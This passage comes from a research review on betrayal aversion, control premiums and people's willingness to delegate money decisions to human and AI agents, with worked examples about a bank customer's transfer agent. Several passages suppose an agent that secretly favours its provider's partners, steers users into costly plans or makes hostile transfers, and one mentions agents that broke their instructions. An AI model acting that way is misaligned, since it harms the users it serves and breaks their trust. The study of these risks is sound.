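The gap was about the same for men and women. It was statistically significant in Oman, the United States and Turkey, marginally significant in Switzerland, and not significant in China or Brazil. Many of the groups had fewer than 30 people, so estimates of the differences between countries are imprecise. The American figures come from the 2004 experiment, so the new evidence is from the other five countries, where the gap averages about 13 points.

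Bohnet and colleagues also give a formula that turns these minimums into a cost of betrayal. Count the good outcome as 1 and the bad outcome as 0 when chance causes it, but as −b when a person does. If someone demands a probability s from chance and m from a person, then

m − (1 − m) × b = s, so b = (m − s) / (1 − m).

With m at 0.55 and s at 0.40, b is one third. The good and bad outcomes are $7 apart, so for someone who values every dollar equally, betrayal hurts about as much as losing another $2.33. This figure is rough because it uses averages. It is also net of any enjoyment people get from having their trust rewarded, so the hurt of betrayal alone may be larger.

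It is unclear how aversion to betrayal grows with the stakes. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that a political leader would rather run a 1% risk of dying in an accident than a 0.8% risk of being killed by a subordinate, but their evidence comes from students who stood to lose $2 or its local equivalent.

### Rival explanations

Perhaps the students disliked unknown odds rather than betrayal. People often prefer gambles with known odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. Nobody in these experiments knew the actual odds when answering, but a stranger's honesty may have seemed harder to guess than a number in a sealed envelope.

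Bohnet and colleagues reply that a student's beliefs about other students' honesty shouldn't affect the minimum she sets. If she would accept a 40% chance, she should write 40% whether she thinks most of her fellow students are honest or dishonest, or has no idea. The same argument counts against the suggestion that students in some countries simply expected less honesty.

The reply holds if people answer as the theory assumes. But a student might take the question to mean "How much reassurance do you want?" and add a margin of safety when unsure. All the students first had to pass a quiz on the payment rules, which makes this misreading less likely. Still, Bohnet and Zeckhauser accept that asking for a minimum could produce different behavior from offering a plain choice.

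Another possible explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The bad outcome is $2 below the sure payment whoever decides, so loss aversion should raise both minimums. It would widen the gap between them only if $8 felt like a bigger loss when a person was responsible, perhaps because the student had been counting on a fair $15.

In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, Aimone and Houser designed an experiment to separate fear of betrayal from explanations of this kind. They held the probability of betrayal fixed and varied whether investors could find out that they had been betrayed. Investment was about one-third lower when investors could find out. Investors who disliked only the odds or the possible loss would have had no reason to invest less. This result is better evidence than the gap in minimums that people expect betrayal to hurt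 and invest less to avoid that hurt.

A related experiment, *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion*, suggests that some institutions make exchange easier by letting people avoid the painful details of a deal that failed. If so, a full log of an AI agent's payments might make delegation feel worse to a customer than a monthly total would, because she would know each time the agent had favored its provider's partners. But the log would also help her catch the agent doing this, so her money would be safer.

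The desire to stay in control is harder to rule out as an explanation for the 22-point gap. Someone who dislikes handing a decision to another person would demand better odds from that person even if she had no fear of betrayal. Other experiments measure this desire separately, as the control premium. Bohnet and Zeckhauser point to studies in which employers pay to punish workers who accept a generous wage and then shirk, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. These studies show that betrayal makes people angry afterwards, but not how much of the gap comes from anticipating that anger.

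### Betrayal by a machine

An AI agent differs from both the marbles and the second student. Somebody designed it, and it chooses how to do its task, but it wouldn't benefit from receiving $22.

Some evidence suggests that people can feel betrayed by objects. Kormylo's dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), describes a study in which Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only 32.6% chose the second, although it nearly halved the risk of death. Koehler and Gershoff found similar reactions to smoke alarms and vaccines.

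They also found that people judge a betrayal more harshly when the betrayer had a duty to protect. Treason by a soldier, for example, seems worse than treason by someone in an unrelated job. Users may therefore feel more hurt when an agent betrays them if its provider advertised it as a loyal assistant rather than as a bill-payment tool.

Vanneste and Puranam (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, theorize that people's trust in an AI depends on how agentic it seems, meaning how far it appears to think, plan and act for itself. An AI that seems more agentic also seems more capable, which raises trust. But people would find betrayal by such an AI more painful, which lowers trust. Giving an agent a name and a voice could therefore make users trust it less.

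In the transfer agent example, the customer's total expected loss was 9.25 if she delegated, counting oversight and the hurt of a betrayal, and 9 if she acted alone. Suppose a friendlier voice leads her to believe that the agent makes no random errors, which lowers the total for delegating by 0.95. If the voice also doubles the hurt of a betrayal from 40 to 80, that adds 1 and brings the total to 9.30. If the hurt rises only to 60, the total is 8.80 and she delegates. The actual risk is the same in each case because only the voice has changed.

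Vanneste and Puranam also argue that the more agency an AI seems to have, the less attention people pay to its designer. They ask whether they can trust the AI rather than the company behind it. In the words of INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings." If so, a charming agent could make a customer forget to ask who earns a commission on her payment plan.

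INSEAD Knowledge mentions a critique of the theory and a response from Vanneste and Puranam. The theory mostly lacks numbers. Under it, a more human-like agent could gain or lose trust, so an experiment that measured only overall trust could not refute it. Researchers would have to measure perceived ability and the expected hurt of betrayal separately.

### The same advice from a person and an algorithm

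The most direct test so far is *Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, *Management Science*, 2025). The study was also a chapter of Kormylo's dissertation, which describes the design and results in detail.

The experimenters recruited 275 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had them join a Zoom call. Each participant played 40 rounds of an investment game with an asset that switched between good and bad spells. In each round, participants could decide how much to invest or let an adviser decide for them. The adviser followed a statistical rule that used past price changes to estimate whether the asset was in a good spell. In a pilot, this rule earned 65% more on average than volunteers did by themselves. Participants knew that people who used the adviser tended to earn more.

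About half of the participants had a human adviser, a third-year MBA student. The experimenter introduced him on the call as Brandon, who was trained in the task. The others had an algorithm, shown on the screen as a graphic. Both advisers gave the same recommendations, because Brandon's job was to submit what the rule produced.

In the first ten rounds there was no warning, and participants used the algorithm 56.9% of the time and Brandon 55.6%. Then some of them read that the adviser earned money according to how often he (or it) invested, and would occasionally over-invest on purpose. Others read that the adviser occasionally made accidental errors. Both warnings said that the problem increased the participant's risk and explained a small share of past losses. The remaining participants received no warning. The dissertation reports how often each group used its adviser in the 30 rounds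 that followed:

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Deliberate over-investment | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about errors had no effect on the use of Brandon, but the warning about self-interest cut it by 16 percentage points. Participants who received the self-interest warning about Brandon earned $2.15 less, out of about $10.29, than those who received no warning, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.07). In a questionnaire afterwards, they reported more concern about being misled and feeling betrayed, while participants with the algorithm did not report more of either after the same warning. The abstract of *Till Tech Do Us Part* in *Management Science* gives the same conclusions and puts the loss of earnings at 20%.

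The evidence that people react differently to the two advisers is stronger than the evidence that they have no fear of betrayal by an algorithm. Use of the algorithm rose by about 5.5 points under the self-interest warning, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 19. The gap between the reactions to the two advisers was about 21 points (p = 0.03), but it shrank to 18 points and became only marginally significant once Kormylo adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

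He also suggests that participants showed a little betrayal aversion toward the algorithm at first, which wore off after about ten rounds. His own estimates give this little support, because they show use of the algorithm in the first ten rounds after the warning at less than one point below its level without a warning.

A second experiment, with 123 undergraduates at Virginia Tech, used a different human adviser and gave no warning about errors. The self-interest warning lowered use of the human adviser from about 42% to 30% and earnings by $2.13. The drop in use was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), since just 48 students had a human adviser. Use of the algorithm rose from about 31% to 38%, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two reactions was clearer (p = 0.03). Students who received no warning used the human more than the algorithm, so they don't seem to have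 preferred algorithms in general.

It is less clear why the warning mattered only for humans. Participants met the human adviser on a video call, while the algorithm had no name, face or voice. Kormylo acknowledges that this contact may have created the trust that the warning then damaged. A human adviser they had never met might have lost fewer users. Participants may also have expected a self-interested person to over-invest more often than a program would, in which case they were reacting to the odds of over-investment as well as to the hurt of betrayal.

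Participants were not necessarily wise to be calm about the algorithm. They had been warned that it was designed to earn revenue by investing often, so it served interests that differed from theirs. According to Vanneste and Puranam, people should look to the designer especially when an algorithm is faceless, yet this warning about the design did not reduce the algorithm's use. Participants lost nothing by ignoring the warning in this game, because the algorithm still outperformed their own decisions. But a bank customer whose agent steers her into an expensive payment plan would lose money, and she may not be suspicious enough to check.

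### Delegating to an AI and facing someone else's

In three studies, Candrian and Scherer found that people preferred delegating to an AI over a human, and that the preference was stronger when the decision involved losses. This fits a fear of betrayal if people find it worse to lose money through another person's choice than through a program's. It could also mean that they expect a human to panic or choose badly when there is money to lose.

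In their third study, Candrian and Scherer varied transparency about how the agent reached its decisions. More transparency increased delegation to humans but not to the AI, possibly because people worry about a human's motives and seeing how the person decides reassures them. They may have worried less about the AI's motives to begin with.

In the investing experiment in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, participants acting as clients were most willing to delegate to algorithms, less willing to delegate to finance professionals whose pay rose and fell with the client's results, and least willing to delegate to professionals on a fixed fee. Clients therefore cared whether a professional's interests matched theirs. Clients who tended to blame others were also more likely to delegate, a tendency unrelated to the agent's performance. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and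 Merkle (2023) let young investors tie their pay to a human fund manager or to an algorithm. The investors had no strong preference for either and mainly cared about returns.

People react differently when the AI acts for someone else. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 3,552 people for *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Of these, 2,905 played five standard games in pairs, and the other 647 tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. In each pair, ChatGPT could take over the decisions of one player, who still received the winnings. The other player gave two answers, one in case the human decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

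In the trust game, 74% of people trusted a human partner and 62% trusted ChatGPT. People also sent back about 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, 49% cooperated with ChatGPT and 56% with a human. People also made lower offers when dividing a sum of money with ChatGPT. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), estimated that these reactions lowered average earnings by 6%.

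These results can be reconciled with the investment experiments. A person trusts when she thinks the odds of being treated well are above the minimum she demands. Kormylo's results suggest that people may demand less of a machine, because betrayal by one hurts less. But they may also expect worse behavior from a machine that works for the other side, and trust falls if their estimate drops further than their minimum does. Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, by 2.08 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also said they cared less about equality when the AI decided, so some of the drop in trust may have come from indifference to the person behind the machine. The experiment did not measure minimum acceptable probabilities, which would have shown how much each factor mattered.

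Some participants customized the AI by answering seven questions about their personality, such as whether they leaned towards selfishness or altruism. ChatGPT then decided as a person with those answers would. Their partners thought the customized AI represented the participants somewhat better, but they didn't treat it any better.

When players could not tell whether they faced a human or ChatGPT, they behaved about as they did towards a human, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. People delegated 41% of the time when their partners could not tell, and 38% of the time when their partners would find out. Fear of the AI therefore seems to depend heavily on being told that it is there. If a tenant's AI agent writes to her landlord, he may reply more warmly if he thinks she wrote the message herself, but he might well object if he found out that she hadn't.

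The same problem arises in lending. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) used a modified trust game in which a lender could decide on a loan herself or delegate the decision. Borrowers were less likely to repay if she delegated, and less likely still if she delegated to an algorithm rather than a person. They explained that the lender had put in little effort and was hardly involved. Lenders were nonetheless more willing to delegate to algorithms than to people.

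A delegator could easily miss this risk. She may judge correctly that the algorithm will not cheat her, and still lose money because the borrower feels he owes less to someone who left the decision to software. An algorithm that was more capable or more closely aligned with her would not necessarily fix this, since the borrower is reacting to her choice to delegate.

Dvorak and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the borrowers' explanation. If people punish a lack of effort, they should treat a partner who chose to delegate worse than one whose decision was randomly assigned to ChatGPT. But players were about equally generous in both cases, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behavior, and the difference was not significant. Loans may be different because borrowers expect a lender to take an interest in them. People may also say "lack of effort" when they just dislike dealing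 with a machine.

### Agents that talk

The algorithm in Kormylo's experiments was a graphic on a waiting page, and Candrian and Scherer published their studies before the release of ChatGPT. An agent in 2026 can discuss the rent with its user, give reasons for paying early and apologize for a mistaken payment. It may seem more like Brandon than like the graphic, and users may fear betrayal by it as they would by him. People who have read about agents that broke their instructions may also be more suspicious than Kormylo's participants were.

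People do seem more willing to take advice from a human-like AI. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic* reports on studies in which people preferred financial advice from their romantic partners to advice from an AI. Giving the AI a name reduced this preference, and feeling that an adviser cared about their financial well-being mattered more to people than its skill with data. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, with no money at stake. The studies also measured how readily people accepted advice, so they don't show how people would react if an adviser that seemed to care turned out to be earning a commission.

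Explaining an agent's reasoning could have the opposite effect from giving it a name. According to INSEAD Knowledge, people are more likely to see agency in an AI when they don't understand how it reaches its conclusions. An agent that explains its reasoning might then seem more like a tool, and a bad payment would feel more like an accident. This would make delegation less frightening, but it would make it safer only if the explanation was accurate and the customer used it to catch mistakes.

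The effect of an apology is harder to predict, and none of these experiments included one. "I'm sorry, I should have asked you first" may suggest goodwill, but it also suggests that the agent could have asked and chose not to, which might make a wrong payment feel more like a betrayal. The effect may also depend on whether the agent repeats the mistake, since a customer who receives the same apology every month has good reason to stop believing it.

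Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method could help test whether conversation makes people fear betrayal by an AI agent. Researchers could offer people the same gamble, decided by a draw of marbles, a silent algorithm, an agent that talks, or a person. Each participant would be assigned one of these and state the lowest chance of a good outcome she would accept. If people demanded about as high a chance from the talking agent as from the person, conversation would have restored the fear of betrayal that Kormylo found missing. The researchers could then add an explanation or an apology and see whether the minimum changed. To distinguish betrayal from error, they would also have to tell participants whether a bad outcome came from a mistake or from the agent serving someone else's interests.

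## Experiments on the wish to keep control

The customer in the worked example turned down the transfer agent with a daily hold because a betrayal would hurt her, even though it would have saved her 0.75 on average. If she had no fear of betrayal, she would still turn it down if her control premium were more than 0.75. Economists have been measuring control premiums in the laboratory for more than a decade.

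People usually have practical reasons to keep a decision, which makes it hard to measure how much they value control for its own sake. The customer may plan to dispute a bill, or think that she makes fewer mistakes than the agent. She then wants control for its results and would give it up if she were guaranteed equally good ones. Economists call this the instrumental value of control. Its intrinsic value is what she would pay to decide even if the results were the same either way. Researchers can isolate the intrinsic value by asking people what results they expect and adjusting for their answers, or by setting up a choice in which the results are equally good whoever decides.

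### Authority between people

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model of authority into a laboratory game. A principal and an agent faced several projects that looked identical until investigated. One project was best for the principal and another for the agent. Each player chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of finding out what every project was worth. Higher effort cost more. Whoever held authority then picked one project. The principal held authority at first, but could give it to the agent before either chose an effort level.

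As in the model, giving the agent authority gave him more reason to investigate. If his favourite project also paid the principal well, she could expect to earn more by delegating, but principals did so in only about 40% of these cases. By the principals' own estimates of how hard the agents would work, delegating would have earned them more in a clear majority of cases, so pessimism about the agents doesn't explain their reluctance.

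Many principals seem to have disliked being overruled. A principal who delegated and then investigated might see the agent choose his favourite project over hers. Fehr and colleagues compared these principals with others who had also delegated but had found out nothing. Both groups received the same payment from the agent's favourite project, but the overruled principals were less likely to delegate in the next round. Principals also delegated more in a version of the game where they never found out anything, even though delegation was less profitable there. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep authority partly to avoid regret, since a principal who knows which project she would have picked can see how much she lost by delegating.

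A bank customer might therefore hand over a choice she has no opinion about, such as which payment service to use, more readily than one she has an opinion about. Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022), in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency*, similarly found in a large experiment that people were more willing to give up a choice when they were less sure what they would choose, apparently because this spared them from deciding.

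In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, the principals knew that the agent would favour his own project. Their reluctance to delegate may have been partly a dislike of losing out to another person's self-interest. This is close to betrayal aversion, although the agents broke no promise. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) later measured the intrinsic value of decision rights directly, also in a task where one person's decision affected others. In *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) credit that study with inspiring their method but point out that it did not isolate the wish to run one's own affairs.

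### Betting on oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports an experiment in which nobody could gain from a participant's loss. According to the 2012 working paper, each participant saw ten questions from a quiz she would take and ten from a quiz her partner would take, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. She then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she answered a certain question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed her own estimates but not the questions, so she had no new information when she chose.

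Suppose a participant thought she had a 60% chance of winning $20 by betting on herself and a 65% chance by betting on her partner. Betting on herself would lower her expected winnings by $1, which is 5% of $20. Given their estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of what she expected to earn from the bets, or between $0.62 and $1.19 according to the working paper.

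In the working paper, the premium varied a lot between participants. The most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to avoid control. Information about the partner's ability did little to reduce the premium, so it doesn't seem to come from uncertainty about the partner.

People also bet on themselves because they overrate their own abilities. The working paper attributes 66% of the excess bets to overconfidence and 34% to the control premium. The cause affects what a bank should tell a customer who insists on making her own transfers. If she overrates herself, she is losing money without realizing it, and a record of her mistakes might change her mind. A customer with a control premium knows what she is giving up, and Owens and colleagues doubt that her lost earnings should count as a loss of welfare in the same way.

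The measured premium may be too low. Another 22 participants chose between the bets while looking at the questions, without first estimating any probabilities, and they bet on themselves significantly more often. Owens and colleagues think people hold back from paying for control when they see numbers showing what it costs. But the researchers didn't measure these participants' beliefs, so overconfidence may explain some of the increase.

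A participant who bet on herself also had to do the answering, so the premium may reflect a wish for self-reliance more than a wish for authority. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux tested independence from others, power, and self-reliance as possible motives in France and Japan. Only self-reliance was significant in either country.

### Paying to choose between equals

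Freundt and colleagues made the results equally good. Participants first chose ten times between two gambles. One always paid 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 points with a 75% chance, which comes to 1,350 on average. The other paid either 600 points or a larger amount, X, with equal chances, and X changed from one choice to the next. For someone who cares only about the average, the gambles are equally good when

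0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × X = 1,350, so X = 2,100.

A more cautious person needs a higher X to like both gambles equally. Freundt and colleagues estimated this X for each participant, offered her that pair of gambles, and measured how much she would pay to choose between them herself instead of letting another person choose. Because she liked both equally, she had nothing to lose whichever gamble the other person chose.

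In two online experiments with a total of 1,422 people, the right to choose accounted for an average of 5.2% of the decision's value. About 54% of participants would pay to choose, 19% would pay nothing, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. Small errors in estimating a participant's X could give her a practical reason to choose for herself, but the average was almost the same (5.3%) among the half of participants whose choices were most consistent and whose X was therefore most precise.

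In another version, a coin flip decided if the participant didn't. The average premium fell by half but remained above zero. People therefore seem to dislike both giving up a choice and having another person make it. This is hard to reconcile with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that independence from others was not a significant motive, though their tasks were different.

Judging by the coin result, only a small part of the 22-point gap between strangers and marbles in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment seems to come from a dislike of leaving the choice to another person. The 22 points are worth $1.54 on a gamble worth about $11. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the person and the coin is about 2.6% of the decision's value, which would be around 30 cents on the same gamble. The comparison is rough because the participants, stakes and tasks were different.

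### The price of delegating to an AI

People who want to decide for themselves should be reluctant to delegate to anyone, so what looks like distrust of AI may partly be this general reluctance. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) tested this in two laboratory experiments where participants' earnings depended on their decisions. One experiment was about hiring, which they class as a social decision, and the other was about forecasting, an analytical one. The experiments also differed in how many decisions participants faced. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent, so they could compare the same person's attitudes to both.

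*Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, an earlier paper by the same economists, describes a way to measure this reluctance in money by varying how much people earn if they cede control to an algorithm. For example, a menu might offer a participant $10 for a correct forecast of her own, and amounts from $7 to $13 for a correct forecast by the algorithm. If she thinks the two are equally accurate but switches to the algorithm only when it pays $11, she needs an extra $1 per correct forecast to give up the decision.

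In the 2025 experiments, participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better. They were still more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that the main obstacle may be a general preference for making one's own decisions, and that efforts to get people to use algorithms should address concerns about control as well as build trust.

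The preference for delegating to the AI rather than the human agrees with Candrian and Scherer's results. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) also found this preference for moral decisions, in two experiments with 5,639 people. The preference is good evidence that participants' reluctance to delegate did not come from distrust of AI, because distrust would have made them more willing to delegate to the human than to the AI.

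The conclusion that participants wanted to decide for themselves is less secure. A participant may accept that an agent outperforms most people and still believe she is better than the agent. Such overconfidence would make her avoid both agents. In the 2012 analysis by Owens and colleagues, it explained more of people's reluctance than the control premium did.

### Telling control from betrayal

A customer who fears betrayal worries about what the agent might decide, whereas a customer with a control premium wants to make the decision herself. Evidence that nobody earns a commission on her payments, or a spending cap enforced by the bank, would reassure the first customer. The second might turn down even an agent that was certain to do what she would have done. She would probably value a button to approve each payment more than a cap.

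The two motives also respond differently to the odds. If c is the control premium, p is the chance that a betrayal gets through and k is how much each betrayal hurts, the extra cost of delegating is

c + p × k.

In the worked example, p × k was 1, so a customer with a control premium of 1 and no fear of betrayal would also refuse the agent. But if the provider stopped every hostile transfer, p would be zero, and only the customer with the control premium would still count an extra 1 against the agent.

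An experiment could therefore separate the wish to keep control from the aversion to betrayal by varying the share of bad outcomes that are deliberate. Suppose every participant faces a 20% chance of a bad outcome, whether she decides for herself or delegates. One group learns that all the agent's bad outcomes are accidents, a second learns that half are deliberate, and a third learns that all are deliberate. If people in the three groups ask for $1.00, $1.40 and $1.80 respectively to delegate, the control premium is $1.00 and each betrayal hurts as much as losing $4. The total has to stay at 20% because otherwise even people who cared only about money would ask for more as betrayal became more likely.

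*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) uses part of this design. An informed worker's interests match the manager's in three situations and oppose them in a fourth, and the experiment varies how likely the fourth is. To show how much managers mind betrayal itself, it would also have to adjust the chance of accidents so that the total chance of a bad outcome stayed the same.

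Running the experiment with both a human and an AI would show whether Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's results fit with Kormylo's. People may want about the same compensation for giving up a decision to either, plus an extra amount when the agent is human because betrayal by a human hurts more. That would explain why participants underused both agents but underused the AI less. This is conjecture, though, and people could also favour the AI because they think it is more accurate.

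### Trading control for better results

People give up control more easily when they expect good results from the alternative. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) asked participants whether they would use a human expert or an algorithm to make a decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each option had either good or poor expected results, and either acted automatically or left the final say to the participant.

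In the first experiment, British participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, at an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, they had £1 of real money to invest at the same returns, and those with the final say could press a button to buy or abort. In the third, they imagined using a dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate. The table gives the number of points by which better results, or a final say, moved people towards the algorithm.

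| Decision | Participants | Better results | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 2.40 | 0.50 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 210 | 2.04 | No significant effect |
| Imagined dating service | 210 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

Participants slightly favoured the human expert for dating but had no significant preference in either investment experiment. Schaap and Bosse conclude that people weigh control against benefits and that the balance depends on the kind of decision.

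These results don't contradict the evidence for a control premium, because participants compared two delegates and couldn't choose to invest without help, whereas Owens and colleagues' participants compared a delegate with themselves. Control might also have made more difference if the gap between the returns, 21% and 3%, had been smaller. Few people would have strong feelings about a £1 trade that was over within minutes.

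The large effect in the dating experiment could reflect a wish for better results rather than for control itself. A person looking for a partner probably knows better than any matchmaker whom she would like to meet, so having the final say helps her avoid a bad date. The same applies to an AI agent when success depends on the user's taste. A customer may want to approve the birthday present her agent chooses for her sister but not care how it pays the water bill.

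Other experiments suggest that people's reluctance depends on what the algorithm is trying to do. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, from the Swiss economics institute TWI, describes research in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to use one that picked the highest average payoff. Clearly fewer used one that tried to predict their choice from their earlier ones, and dissatisfaction with its choices was not the main reason. A general wish to decide for themselves should have made people equally reluctant to use either algorithm. An AI agent that guesses what its user wants is more like the second algorithm, so people's willingness to use the first may be a poor predictor of how they will feel about agents.

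### When a government delegates

Citizens seldom get to choose whether a public office uses AI, so they can lose a sense of control without having delegated anything themselves. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a survey experiment on this in the United Kingdom. Participants read about either people or AI handling tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions. Some descriptions of the AI emphasized its efficiency. Others emphasized that its decisions were hard to understand, that the government could not easily stop using it, or that citizens had no clear way to challenge it.

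The descriptions that emphasized efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Those that drew attention to one of the three problems sharply lowered both in all three policy areas. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI until citizens notice how little control they have left.

People unsurprisingly felt less in control after reading that they could not challenge a decision. The effect of the favourable descriptions is more informative, because a survey that asked only about trust would have missed the loss of control. But Wuttke and colleagues measured people's feeling of control. A single citizen has very little actual influence over a tax office, and it may be the same whether a clerk or a program checks her return.

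### Control that reassures without protecting

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming algorithm aversion* that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Schaap and Bosse build on this study, among others. A slight adjustment can't improve a forecast by much, so one objection is that this kind of control makes an algorithm feel less risky without making it less risky.

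In the transfer example, delegating without the daily hold gives the customer a higher average loss than acting alone (9.75 against 9), so she should refuse. Suppose the provider now lets her adjust each transfer by up to $20. She changes every transfer by the full amount, on hunches that point the right way half the time. Her average loss rises slightly to 9.79, and a hostile agent can still do almost all the damage it could do before. If the adjustment makes her feel in charge, she may accept an agent that she was right to refuse. The daily hold would lower her loss to 8.25, even though it gives her nothing to adjust.

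But reassurance can also help. If there were no chance that the agent was hostile, her loss would be 5.04 if she delegated with the adjustment and 9 if she acted alone. The adjustment would then help her by leading her to use a better method than her own. Whether it helps depends on whether the agent was worth using in the first place, and she can't learn that from how much control she feels she has.

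Schaap and Bosse's experiment with real money showed that having the final say doesn't always make people more willing to delegate. Who starts the handover may matter more. *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) compares how users respond when the technology allocates a task and when they allocate it themselves. For example, a customer might ask her agent to pay an overdue bill, or the agent might detect the bill and start paying it unprompted. The payment and its risks could be identical, but in the second case she doesn't get to decide whether to delegate. Someone with a control premium should mind this, but someone who fears betrayal might not, unless the unprompted payment made her wonder who stood to gain from it.

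RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes research on social dilemmas, in which what is best for one person clashes with what is best for the group. Participants instructed an agent by writing its rules, setting its goals, selecting its training data or writing its prompt. Although they kept full control over how it would play, delegating still appeared to change their preferences or how they would act.

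To find out whether a control such as an approval button protects people, researchers would have to plant errors and malicious transfers among an agent's proposals and count how many users stop. A user who approves every request out of habit would stop none, even if the button made her feel safer.

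## Experiments on judging an agent's ability and interests

A customer who approves every payment without reading it may be careless, or she may have concluded that the agent chooses as she would. If she is right, she loses little by not reading. Experimenters can test how accurate such judgments are by asking people to predict an AI's choices and comparing the predictions with its actual choices.

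### Predicting an AI's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports such an experiment with 300 people in the United States. In January 2025, the participants made nine decisions for real money, such as how much to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o had made when given the same problems on behalf of a human user. They could read the chatbot's instructions, which didn't describe the user's preferences. A prediction within 10% of the right answer earned a small bonus.

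The table gives the averages for six of the decisions.

| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Payment in 60 days that is as good as 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
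| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same gift when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. In eight of them, people anticipated between 8% and 20% of the difference. In the remaining one, the first bet in the table, they expected the AI to bet slightly more than they did, and it bet far less. (He and colleagues' accuracy score ignores the direction of the error, so it credits participants with 15% here too.)

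A user couldn't correct for this by assuming that AI is always more cautious or always kinder than people. GPT-4o bet less than people on one gamble and more on the other. It gave more to strangers but cooperated much less. The bets suggest that it reacted more strongly to the odds than people did. The average return on 100 tokens rose from 105 in the first gamble to 125 in the second, and GPT-4o raised its bet from 12% of its tokens to 62%, while people raised theirs from 32% to 46%.

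Participants also expected the AI to share their personal tastes. For most problems, someone who chose 10 tokens more than the average participant predicted that the AI would choose about 4 more, even though the correct answer was the same for everyone. Participants might have been repeating their earlier answers, so He and colleagues also asked them to predict how much the AI would give away out of 200 tokens, a decision they had not made themselves. More generous participants still predicted that the AI would give more.

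This habit can be reasonable, because a person who knows little about others can treat her own choice as a clue to theirs. In September 2025, He and colleagues had 300 new participants predict other people's choices instead of an AI's. These participants relied on their own choices about as heavily as the earlier ones had, but their predictions were far more accurate. The habit therefore works tolerably well for predicting people, but badly when an AI doesn't choose as they do.

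People who used generative AI at least two days a week, or who paid for it, were no more accurate than the rest. The 11% who copied text from the page during the study made errors about 15% smaller, perhaps because some of them pasted the problems into a chatbot. If so, trying the task on a chatbot helped them more than general experience with AI did.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and here it had to answer without reasoning first. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think the second error will last longer, because even if an AI gives everyone the same answer, people who want different things will each tend to expect one that suits them. An agent with access to its user's history could adapt to her, but she may still overestimate how well it does.

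### When a better agent leaves its user worse off

He and colleagues use a model to work out how these errors affect delegation. In the transfer example, a customer who moves the average amount every month has an average loss of 9. Suppose that she has no time to read the invoices, and that an agent reads them perfectly but moves $700 too much. Its bias, b, is 7, so delegating would cost her 7² = 49. If she anticipates only a share r of the bias, she expects to lose

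(r × b)².

With r at one half, she expects 12.25 and refuses, which is the right decision.

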